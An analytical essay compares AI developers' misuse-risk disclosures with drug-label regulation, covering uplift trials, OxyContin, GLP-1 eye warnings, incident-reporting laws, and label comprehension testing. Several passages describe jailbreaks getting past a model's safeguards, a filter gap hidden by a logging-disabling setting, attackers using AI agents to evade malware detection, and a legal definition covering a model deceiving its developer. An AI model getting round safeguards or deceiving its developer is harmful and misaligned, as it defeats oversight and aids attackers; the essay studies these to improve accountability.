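Before its trial, Anthropic's analysis of the threat suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the participants' plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each "± 13%", and all participants made critical errors. Anthropic considered the resulting uplift of 2.53 times too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger protections.

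Groups this small can't support such fine distinctions. Anthropic doesn't explain what "± 13%" means. If it is the plausible range for each average, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), a range that includes both of the company's thresholds. The upper threshold was also unreachable in practice, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative test for significant risk, a gain of 80 percentage points, was impossible to meet too, since the largest possible gain was 75. Readers who saw that Opus 4 had scored well below the upper threshold could not have known that it was unreachable without doing the arithmetic.

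In another trial, Anthropic tested uplift with safeguards in place, which is closer to what a developer needs for a statement of residual risk. It divided 24 people with a scientific or technical education but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems.

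This suggests that getting past a filter doesn't always give a user the full benefit of the model, because the jailbreak may make the answers worse. But a moderate benefit could easily go undetected in a group of eight, and Anthropic cautions that the result may not apply to other jailbreaks.

The estimate of 4.16 in the second row of the table is less precise than it looks, because just ten people without a scientific background supplied the answers for six of the eight sets of problems. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so people who were better at using AI might have gained more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

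Hong and colleagues ran a much longer trial, with 39 four-hour sessions, but it was less conclusive than they had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial was therefore likely to show no significant difference even if AI helped a good deal.

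The intermediate results look better for AI. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group grew cells successfully, a significant difference. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

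*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two 2026 trials, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Neither trial was designed to test this. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their result provides little evidence about graduate students.

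### False security or false alarm

Some researchers worry that reassuring trial results could be misleading. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, that flawed assessments "may create a false sense of security". They think developers put too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and found that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

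Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) similarly argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio.

Hong and colleagues argue that the written tests overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Brent and McKelvey's evidence has the same weakness, because they held the conversations with the models themselves. Correct instructions don't prove that a beginner could have obtained or followed them.

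A later analysis of the laboratory trial supports part of each argument. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for the task of assembling pieces of DNA. Only 29 of the 77 participants started the lab work with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because the original records suggested that 56 participants had chosen the right materials and only 12 had succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

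Many participants therefore failed at a step they could have solved on a computer, often after a model gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The written tests did overstate how useful the 2025 models were to novices, but partly because the models made errors that developers can fix. A developer that cites the 2025 trial as reassurance about a current model should say that the result partly reflected such errors and name the models tested. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

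Asking experts isn't a reliable substitute for a new trial. Before the results came out, the virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The survey included only 17 virologists, but developers often base their own ratings on fewer experts.

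### The original OxyContin label

Some drug labels have to account for deliberate misuse. When the FDA approved the slow-release opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995, its label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No clinical study had tested this claim on people who misuse opioids. It was plausible because a drug that reaches the brain slowly gives less of a high, but it held only for whole tablets. People soon found that they could crush a tablet and snort or inject a dose meant to last 12 hours.

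The label warned patients not to crush the tablets because this could release a toxic dose at once. In *Prescription Drugs* (2003), investigators for the US Congress noted that this warning may have unintentionally shown people how to abuse the drug. But leaving it out would have endangered patients. AI developers face the same difficulty when they describe how their safeguards fail.

In 2001, the FDA removed the claim about abuse from OxyContin's label and added a boxed warning. In 2007, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, the drug's manufacturer, pleaded guilty to misbranding and admitted that some of its employees had promoted OxyContin as less open to abuse than other painkillers.

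A system card could repeat this mistake with a sentence such as "Our filters are believed to reduce the risk of misuse." A filter may work on ordinary requests, as slow release works in a whole tablet, but an attacker will alter the requests to get past it. Evidence that a filter reduces misuse has to come from people trying to defeat it.

### What the FDA now asks for

In *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), its guidance for companies that want to claim their painkillers deter abuse, the FDA describes four categories of evidence. None was written with AI in mind, but each has a rough equivalent:

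| FDA category | Question about the tablet | Equivalent question about an AI safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Laboratory tests | How hard is it to crush the tablet or extract the drug? | How often does the filter block known jailbreaks? |
| 2. Tests of absorption | How fast does the drug enter the blood after tampering? | How much useful detail remains in a jailbroken answer? |
| 3. Clinical tests of abuse potential | Do experienced recreational users find the tampered drug less appealing? | Do people with a jailbroken model do better than people with only the internet? |
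| 4. Studies after release | Has abuse fallen in the community? | Has real misuse fallen? |

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report contains evidence of the first three kinds. The 99.7% blocking rate is the first kind, and the 24-person trial is the third. For the second, graders counted the useful details in jailbroken answers to the eight chemical weapons questions. On average, these answers scored about 70% as high as an unguarded model's. The jailbroken answers scored higher on one question, 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic writes that the unguarded scores were "consistently much higher". Anthropic also notes that testers stopped once they had a passing answer, so a determined attacker might have obtained more.

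The fourth category of evidence is the hardest to collect for AI. Opioid abuse is common enough for researchers to count overdoses and calls to poison centers. Biological attacks are so rare that a developer could wait decades without learning whether its filter had prevented one. Such evidence may be more feasible to collect for computer crime, which happens every day, but investigators would still have to find out which model the criminals used.

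### The 2010 tablet and heroin

In August 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that is hard to break, crush or dissolve. According to *Protocol*, the plan for a study of overdoses in one health system, the FDA waited until April 2013 to approve a claim that the new tablet was expected to reduce abuse by snorting and injection. The label added that abuse by these routes, and by swallowing, was still possible. This statement is much better than the one from 1995 because doctors could see which kinds of abuse the tablet was meant to prevent and that it would not stop all of them.

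The tablet had much of the effect described on its label. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, an article on Canada's debate over requiring such tablets, cites evidence of declines in snorting, injecting, poison center reports and overdose deaths involving this type of drug. But most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve snorting or injecting tablets, so the new version could have only a limited effect on total opioid deaths. A safeguard against one type of jailbreak has the same limitation if most attackers use another.

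Some people switched drugs. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a study by Theodore Cicero and colleagues of patients entering treatment for opioid dependence between July 2009 and March 2012. After the new tablet appeared, fewer patients used the slow-release drug and more used heroin. In the published version, *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (2012), the share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8%. Some of the patients interviewed had also found ways to get around the new tablet's abuse-deterrent formulation.

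The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a bleaker conclusion in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019). They estimated that the new tablet led to one additional heroin death for every opioid death it prevented. They found that heroin deaths began rising the month after the reformulation, and rose more in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get.

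Other researchers dispute how much of the rise in heroin use was due to the tablet. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* reports mixed findings, including studies that found the move to heroin began before 2010. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, notes that doctors were also under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids, which could have pushed people towards heroin and fentanyl. There is strong evidence that some people switched, but it is less certain that switching canceled out the entire benefit.

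A safeguard on one AI model could have the same effect. Someone Claude refuses to help may try another company's model or download one with no filters. In the formula, *N* falls for Claude and rises for the other model. Anthropic could then accurately report fewer successful attempts on Claude even if the total across all models stayed the same.

The comparison with heroin may be too pessimistic. Heroin was more dangerous than the tablets it replaced, but an attacker who has to switch models may end up with a less capable one. In that case the safeguard still reduces the danger, though by less than the developer's figures suggest. Claude's usage records can show how many people its filters blocked, but not which model, if any, those people used next.

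## Whether reports after release correct the first statement

On November 9, 2026, the FDA ordered the makers of Ozempic, Wegovy and similar drugs to warn about a rare condition that can permanently damage the sight in one eye. People take these drugs, called GLP-1 receptor agonists, for diabetes or to lose weight. The FDA approved the first drug in the class in 2005 (FDA, 2026), so some patients had been taking these drugs for two decades without this warning.

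A warning can come late even when no one was careless. Eyewire, a news site for eye specialists, explains that clinical trials are usually too small to detect rare harms. If a condition strikes 10 people in 100,000 each year, a one-year trial of 3,000 patients would have 0.3 cases on average. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm while a drug is on sale (post-market surveillance) and change the label when they learn something new. A system card is also a first statement, written before most users have tried the model, so it too needs a way to be corrected.

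### From a doctor's report to a new label

Surveillance usually begins with a spontaneous report. If a patient wakes up with blurred vision in one eye, the patient or a doctor can send the regulator a form describing what happened and which drugs the patient was taking. They don't have to prove that a drug was responsible. In *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)*, Britain's medicines regulator asks doctors, patients and caregivers to report any suspected reaction through its Yellow Card scheme. In the United States, a drug company that learns of a serious reaction missing from the label must tell the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts that its drug was the cause.

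The second step is signal detection. One report can't show whether the drug or the patient's diabetes caused the blurred vision, so analysts look for disproportionality, where an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for other drugs. Murray, Schifano and colleagues, in *Potential Eye Disorders in People With and Without Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, searched the FDA's database this way for eye problems among GLP-1 users. Eyes On Eyecare (2026) describes a later analysis that compared doses and formulations using reports from 2017 to 2024.

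The calculation needs only four numbers, which are invented here:

| | Reports of sudden vision loss | Reports of anything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 9,980 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 100 | *d* = 499,900 |

Vision loss accounts for 0.2% of the reports about drug X and 0.02% of the reports about other drugs. The reporting odds ratio compares the two:

reporting odds ratio = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = (20 × 499,900) / (9,980 × 100) ≈ 10

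To get a 95% interval, analysts divide and multiply the result by *e* raised to the power 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*). Here that factor is about 1.62, so the interval runs from 6.2 to 16.2. A common rule is to investigate further when there are at least three cases and the lower end of the interval is above 1.

Every number in the table is a count of reports, and people who took the drug without trouble don't appear in it, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that drug X makes vision loss ten times as likely.

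The third step is therefore a study of health records, which show how many people took the drug and how many of them developed the condition. Diabetes itself can damage the eyes, so researchers usually compare people starting the drug with people starting a different diabetes drug. The FDA funded a study of the GLP-1 signal, and Patorno, Desai and colleagues set out its plan in *Risk of Non-arteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy (NAION) Following GLP-1 Receptor Agonist*. A written protocol makes it harder for researchers to try several comparison groups and report only the most convenient one.

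If the evidence holds up, the last step is a change to the label.

### Missing reports and extra ones

Most side effects are never reported to the regulator. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with the number of reactions known or estimated to have occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors reported serious reactions somewhat more often, but most of those went unreported too.

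Later estimates of the share of cases that get reported vary widely with the product and the harm. Elaine Miller and colleagues (2020) found that the US vaccine reporting system had captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. For statins, Yasser Alatawi and Richard Hansen (2017) estimated that the FDA's database held between 0.01% and 44% of the expected cases, depending on the side effect. Analysts have no standard correction for estimating the number of cases from the number of reports.

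Even heavy under-reporting need not distort the reporting odds ratio. If doctors reported half as many events of every kind, all four numbers in the table would halve and the ratio would still be 10. The ratio becomes misleading when people report one combination of drug and event more readily than the rest, which is what publicity causes. If a news story about drug X and blindness prompts 30 more reports of old cases, the ratio rises from 10 to 25, although the drug is no more dangerous.

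In 2007, the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients of the tablets sold in New Zealand. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie write in *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (2009) that the authorities received 14 reports of side effects in the 30 years before the change and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after it. The active ingredient was the same, and tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets. Many of the patients did feel ill, but worry and news coverage explain the jump in reports better than the tablets do.

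Counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the product. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, found 36 reports of this kind of eye damage among GLP-1 users: 23 for semaglutide (the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy), 10 for tirzepatide, 3 for liraglutide and none for dulaglutide. Semaglutide could have the most reports because it is the most dangerous of the four or because more people use it. And if 94% of cases went unreported, the 36 reports would represent 600 cases.

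### The GLP-1 warning

The new warning is about non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which reduced blood flow to the optic nerve causes sudden, painless loss of some vision in one eye. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) gives the normal incidence in people over 50 as 2.3 to 10.2 cases per 100,000 a year.

In July 2024, researchers reported that patients taking semaglutide at one academic eye clinic had NAION far more often than patients taking other drugs. The FDA saw several weaknesses in the study but thought it worth following up. By the last quarter of 2024, the agency had put GLP-1 drugs and NAION on its public list of potential signals, which the lawyer Tom Lamb reproduces on his blog (Lamb, in *Evaluating Glucagon-like Peptide-1 (GLP-1) Receptor Agonists for Possible Risk of NAION*). The FDA then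 pooled 126 trials and searched the health records of people with diabetes.

| Evidence | Compared with | Result (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eye clinic study, patients with diabetes (semaglutide only) | Other diabetes drugs | 4.28 times the risk (1.62 to 11.29) |
| FDA's pooled trials | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years, against 3.8 |
| FDA's study of health records | DPP-4 inhibitors, a type of diabetes drug | 1.43 times the risk (1.02 to 2.01) |
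| FDA's study of health records | SGLT-2 inhibitors, another type | 1.19 times the risk (0.91 to 1.54) |

The trials included 134,253 patients but only 15 probable cases, 10 on GLP-1 drugs and 5 on placebo. With so few cases, a rough calculation puts the true ratio of risk on the drugs to risk on placebo anywhere from about 0.6 to 5, so the trials alone can't rule out that the drugs make no difference. Animal studies did not show how the drugs could cause the damage.

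Most outside studies find some increase in the risk of NAION. Eyewire reports one in which 35 people taking semaglutide or tirzepatide developed it within two years, compared with 19 in a matched group, and the drug group's risk was 1.76 times as high. AJMC describes another that used the records of more than 3.8 million older Americans and linked NAION to both semaglutide and liraglutide.

The estimates became much smaller as the evidence improved. In the FDA's database of spontaneous reports, the reporting odds ratio for semaglutide and NAION has reached 17.6. The eye clinic study found about four times the normal risk, while the FDA's larger study found a ratio between 1.2 and 1.4 for the whole class. These figures measure different things, but a reader who saw only the first would have been badly misled about the risk. Spontaneous reports helped here in deciding what to investigate but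 would have been a poor basis for the wording of the label.

The FDA called the risk "potential" and put the new text under warnings and precautions, which doesn't require proof that the drug is the cause, rather than adding it as a boxed warning. Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, told ABC News that the data "do not establish a cause-and-effect relationship" (*FDA orders new warning on GLP-1 drugs over rare eye condition*, 2026). That doesn't contradict the FDA, which didn't claim to have established one.

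Doctors also get instructions that are useful whether the true ratio is 1.2 or 4. They should tell patients to report sudden vision loss immediately, refer those who do to an eye specialist, and consider stopping the drug if the diagnosis is NAION.

Within a week, even a careful bulletin for prescribers had lost some of the FDA's meaning. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) described a warning about "a risk", leaving out "potential", and wrote that how the drugs raise the risk is unclear, which assumes that they do. It also printed the rates from the health records as "32 events", "31 events" and "26 events", omitting that these were per 100,000 person-years.

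The US label changed 28 months after the eye clinic study and about two years after the FDA listed the signal. The European Medicines Agency acted sooner, concluding in June 2025 that NAION was a "very rare" side effect of semaglutide, affecting up to 1 in 10,000 users. The American delay probably did little harm. If the pooled trial estimate is right, the drugs cause 2.6 extra cases per 100,000 person-years, or about 260 a year among ten million users. Specialists quoted by epocrates said in May 2026 that even a risk several times higher than normal would add few cases. A two-year delay would matter more if the side effect were more common or more deadly.

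### What AI developers have to report

AI developers now have legal duties to report some incidents:

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as theft of a model, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
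| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial services department | Starts in January 2027 |

The EU Act requires reports "without undue delay", but the deadlines in the table come from the code of practice. The code also asks for an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

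The deadlines are at least as strict as those for drug companies, but far fewer events must be reported. A drug company has to report even a suspected serious reaction. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm.

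As a result, a safeguard could fail for months without the developer having to report an incident. Drug regulation has a separate rule for this kind of failure: a company that discovers it has shipped a batch that is contaminated or doesn't meet its specification has to alert the FDA within three working days, even if no patient has been hurt. A filter that isn't running is more like a bad batch than a side effect, and none of the three sets of incident rules clearly covers it. Companies following the EU code do have to update their confidential model report when something has materially undermined its safety argument. That update could alert the AI Office to a failed filter, but the public wouldn't see it.

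Researchers outside government can't learn much from the incident reports either. Anyone can search the FDA's database of drug reactions, and academics have used it to look for eye problems among GLP-1 users. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

### What developers disclose about misuse

Developers also publish accounts of misuse voluntarily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means copying Claude's abilities into another model without permission.

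The cases are detailed. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they didn't. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

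This is better evidence about real attackers than any laboratory test can supply, but it is more like a set of case reports than a survey. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. It describes uplift in terms of an attack's speed, scale and depth, but doesn't compare the attackers with similar criminals working without AI. The company told the Associated Press (2026) that it blocked each malicious activity it identified, but that doesn't show how many it missed.

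Anthropic found only one case of malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models, which involved distillation, and points to the models' safeguards as an explanation. The safeguards may explain the result, but both models were available for only part of the nine months, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to organizations it had vetted. A fair comparison with older Claude models would require the number of cases per million conversations for each model.

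The same problem affects the company's regular statistics. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It can ban accounts for any violation of its terms, including use from a country it doesn't serve. A higher figure next time could result from more misuse, more customers or better detection. Anthropic's child safety figures for the first half of 2026 list 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images, so the total depends heavily on what the matching tool can recognize.

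Publicity also distorts counts of AI incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that compiles incidents and hazards from news stories. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about Anthropic's own August risk report. A developer can therefore raise its own count by publishing problems that another developer would keep quiet about. The entry's AI-generated summary also attributes Anthropic's decision not to release an internal model, Model 2, to concerns about its risks, but the company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

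News coverage can also make the cases sound worse. The biological section of the September document describes scientists doing risky research with Claude's help. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described this as researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons". A count of AI-assisted weapons programs based on that month's headlines would have been too high by several.

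### Eleven months without filters

The best example so far of a developer correcting its own statement of misuse risk came after the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude's answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Other companies had hired and vetted these people, and many of those companies could not have screened out even an attacker with modest skills.

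The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing unusual appeared in the logs. This is an extreme form of under-reporting, because the fault that created the danger also prevented reports of it.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5, one of its models, to search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the problem. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have been put to good or bad use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

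This is good evidence that contractors weren't misusing Claude for biology in large numbers, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer before April 2026, so an attacker's requests might look like part of the job. Staff left 348 of the red-teaming transcripts unread. By the rule of three, even if a sample of 30 contains no real problems, up to about one in ten transcripts in the full set could be one.

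Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous messages. Staff could check for this by reading transcripts it didn't flag, but if there were 13 dangerous exchanges among 133 million, they would have to read about ten million to expect to find one. Transcripts also can't show what a contractor did with an answer. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. However, a short conversation might be enough for an expert.

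Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were still off. It now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk from existing chemical and biological weapons in February was "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic changed the rating because an assumption behind it was false, although no one had found a victim or an attacker. A drug company might similarly correct a label after learning that some of its trial data were wrong. thezvi also sees the correction as a reason to be more skeptical when Anthropic argues that another risk is still "very low".

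Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing correction that no regulator had ordered. It said it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault, but The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. When the FDA found evidence of a risk with GLP-1 drugs, it required every manufacturer to warn of it, including Eli Lilly, which pointed out that the FDA had cited no findings specific to Lilly's products. When one company's filters fail, no one can yet require other AI developers to check theirs.

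The correction was also slow and easy to miss. The gap closed in April, but the public didn't learn of it until August 14, in that month's long risk report. Most news stories that day led with the rating for misaligned behavior, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the change to the weapons rating "quiet". Anthropic had revised its rules for updates between risk reports in May, but those updates concern the risks of individual models, and this fault was in a platform that many models shared. A better rule would require a short correction within a few weeks of confirming that a safeguard had failed. The correction would be attached to the old report as well as the new one, because someone who saved the February report has no reason to look for it on page 100 of the next.

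### Whether attacks can be traced to a model

Computer crime is common enough that reports from victims could, in principle, correct a developer's claims within months. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

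Neither warning, as reported, ties the increase to particular models. The British agency said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Both are hard to trace. An open model runs on the attacker's own computer, so its developer never sees the conversation. The developer does have records of resold access, but they are under the name of a customer who may know nothing about it. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

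Investigators can sometimes identify the model used in an attack from evidence the victim has. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware, known as LameHug, whose code named Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder because it contacted an online copy of that model for instructions. Most attackers leave no such clue, since a phishing email or a break-in through an unpatched server looks much the same whichever model the attacker's agent used.

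Tracing works better when a developer and a victim's security company can compare evidence. Anthropic saw the Russian-linked group using Claude in an operation that hijacked hotel wifi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had publicly described the same technique in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's evidence showed how the attack reached its victims, and Anthropic's showed what Claude had contributed.

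Even then, the finding can't easily be added to a system card, because Anthropic names the models in its September cases only as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and each family includes several versions with different abilities and safeguards. A reader of the card for Claude Opus 4.6 can't tell whether the Russian group used that version or an older one. Anthropic could fix this by reporting the version, the dates, the type of account and whether the filters had flagged anything. It could then add the case to that model's card, in a separate list of problems found after release like the one on a drug label.

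Even without those details, the two official warnings provide some evidence about how many people are trying to misuse AI models, the factor in a misuse estimate that developers know least about. A company that assumed few criminals would bother with AI agents should now raise its estimate, whichever model the criminals are using. But the warnings can't show that Astra's safeguards failed or that Claude's held. A customer who asks OpenAI or Anthropic whether its model contributed to the autumn's attacks would have to rely on the company's own search of its logs.

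## How to test a disclosure on its readers before release

A developer can find out in an afternoon whether readers misunderstand its disclosure by giving the draft to ten people and asking them what it means. Discovering that it has misjudged the model itself may take months of reports. Regulators already expect drug companies to test their labels on readers, especially for medicines sold without a prescription.

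FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes the American method for testing these labels. The company picks the few messages that would be most harmful for buyers to misunderstand. Before the test, it sets a pass mark for each one, higher where a mistake would be more dangerous. It recruits a wide range of people, including some who read poorly. They read the label at their own pace and keep it in front of them while an interviewer asks questions. The company then rewrites the parts people misunderstood and tests again.

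Most questions are about an imaginary person, and careless wording can give away the answer. In one of the FDA's examples, Joe gets a rash, stops taking the drug and sees his doctor, and the interviewer asks whether that was okay. Most people would say yes without looking at the label. It is better to ask what Joe should do about the rash. After any yes-or-no question, the interviewer should also ask "Why did you say that?", because someone who guesses will be right half the time.

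A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of readers who answer correctly is above the target. If the target is 90% and 92% of a small group answer correctly, the message fails, because the share among all readers could easily be below 90%.

### The naloxone label

Naloxone is an emergency treatment for opioid overdose. The FDA wanted Americans to be able to buy it without a prescription, but manufacturers told the agency that the cost and effort of consumer studies were an obstacle. So the FDA wrote a model label itself, for the first time, and hired contractors to test it. One of them, RTI, describes two smaller rounds of interviews and revisions before the main study in 2018.

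FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* reports the results for 710 people, among them opioid users, their friends and families, and teenagers. Interviewers asked them to imagine using the product on a friend and to say aloud what they would do. The label met the pass mark for six of its eight main messages. These four cover the first minutes of an emergency:

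| Message | Pass mark | Correct or acceptable answers (95% interval) | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0 to 97.1) | Yes |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9 to 99.0) | Yes |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9 to 92.4) | No |
| Do all three | 85% | 81.1% (78.0 to 83.9) | No |

The average score across all eight messages was about 93%, but almost one person in five failed the full sequence. The most common mistake was about calling 911, which the FDA considered the most important message. Among people who read at an eighth-grade level or below, 67.5% passed the full sequence, compared with 87.9% of the others.

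The wrong answers were useful too. Of the 69 people who got the instruction to call 911 wrong, 25 never mentioned calling. The other 44 would have called, but only after waiting to see the effect of the dose. They had taken in the instruction but missed the word "immediately", so a writer would know to make that word more prominent.

The FDA accepted the label even though it missed two of the pass marks. The 911 message had missed narrowly under strict scoring, and some of the people who failed it had mentioned calling 911 elsewhere in the interview. The agency asked manufacturers to look for better wording but let them use the tested text if they found none. This was reasonable for a drug that saves lives. Still, the FDA had written the label, set the pass marks and decided that the misses were acceptable, although it gave the review to staff who had not run the study.

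### Good averages and failed messages

A high average score can hide a much worse problem than the one with naloxone. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011) tested the information sheet for a real leukemia trial in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet ...* by asking readers to find and explain 21 points. The 55 people who read the original sheet got about 88% of the points right on average, but only 15% of them got all 21, and just 18 could explain what the trial was meant to find out.

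The researchers had already rewritten the sheet twice after watching small groups struggle with it. They shortened sentences, replaced technical words and changed the layout, but cut only repetition. Of the 61 people who read the new version, 66% got every point right and 80% could explain the trial's purpose.

Contraceptive labels have had similar gaps. *Pilot label comprehension study for an over-the-counter combined oral contraceptive pill* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) covers interviews with 163 people. At least 95% understood each of ten main messages, but only 89% understood the eleventh, that someone who has had a blood clot should not take the pill. Buyers with a history of clots need that message most. With a sample of 163, the true share who understand it could be anywhere from about 83% to 93%.

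The result also depends on who marks the answers. When the maker of Opill, a different contraceptive pill, applied to sell it without a prescription, it tested 14 main messages, each with a pass mark of 90%. By the company's count, 88% of participants understood that women who have had breast cancer must not use Opill, and 93% understood that unexplained bleeding was a reason to ask a doctor first. After reading the participants' own words, the FDA (2023) put these figures at 84% and 86%, and found that seven of the 14 messages fell below the pass mark. The FDA had also told the company to include the warning that Opill is not a morning-after pill among its main messages, but the company left it out, and only 76% of participants understood it.

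The published version, *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, reports that nine messages passed and calls the label "well-understood". A reader who saw only this version would not learn that the FDA had graded the same pill's label more harshly. The FDA still approved Opill, because it treats a missed pass mark as one consideration among many.

### The European version

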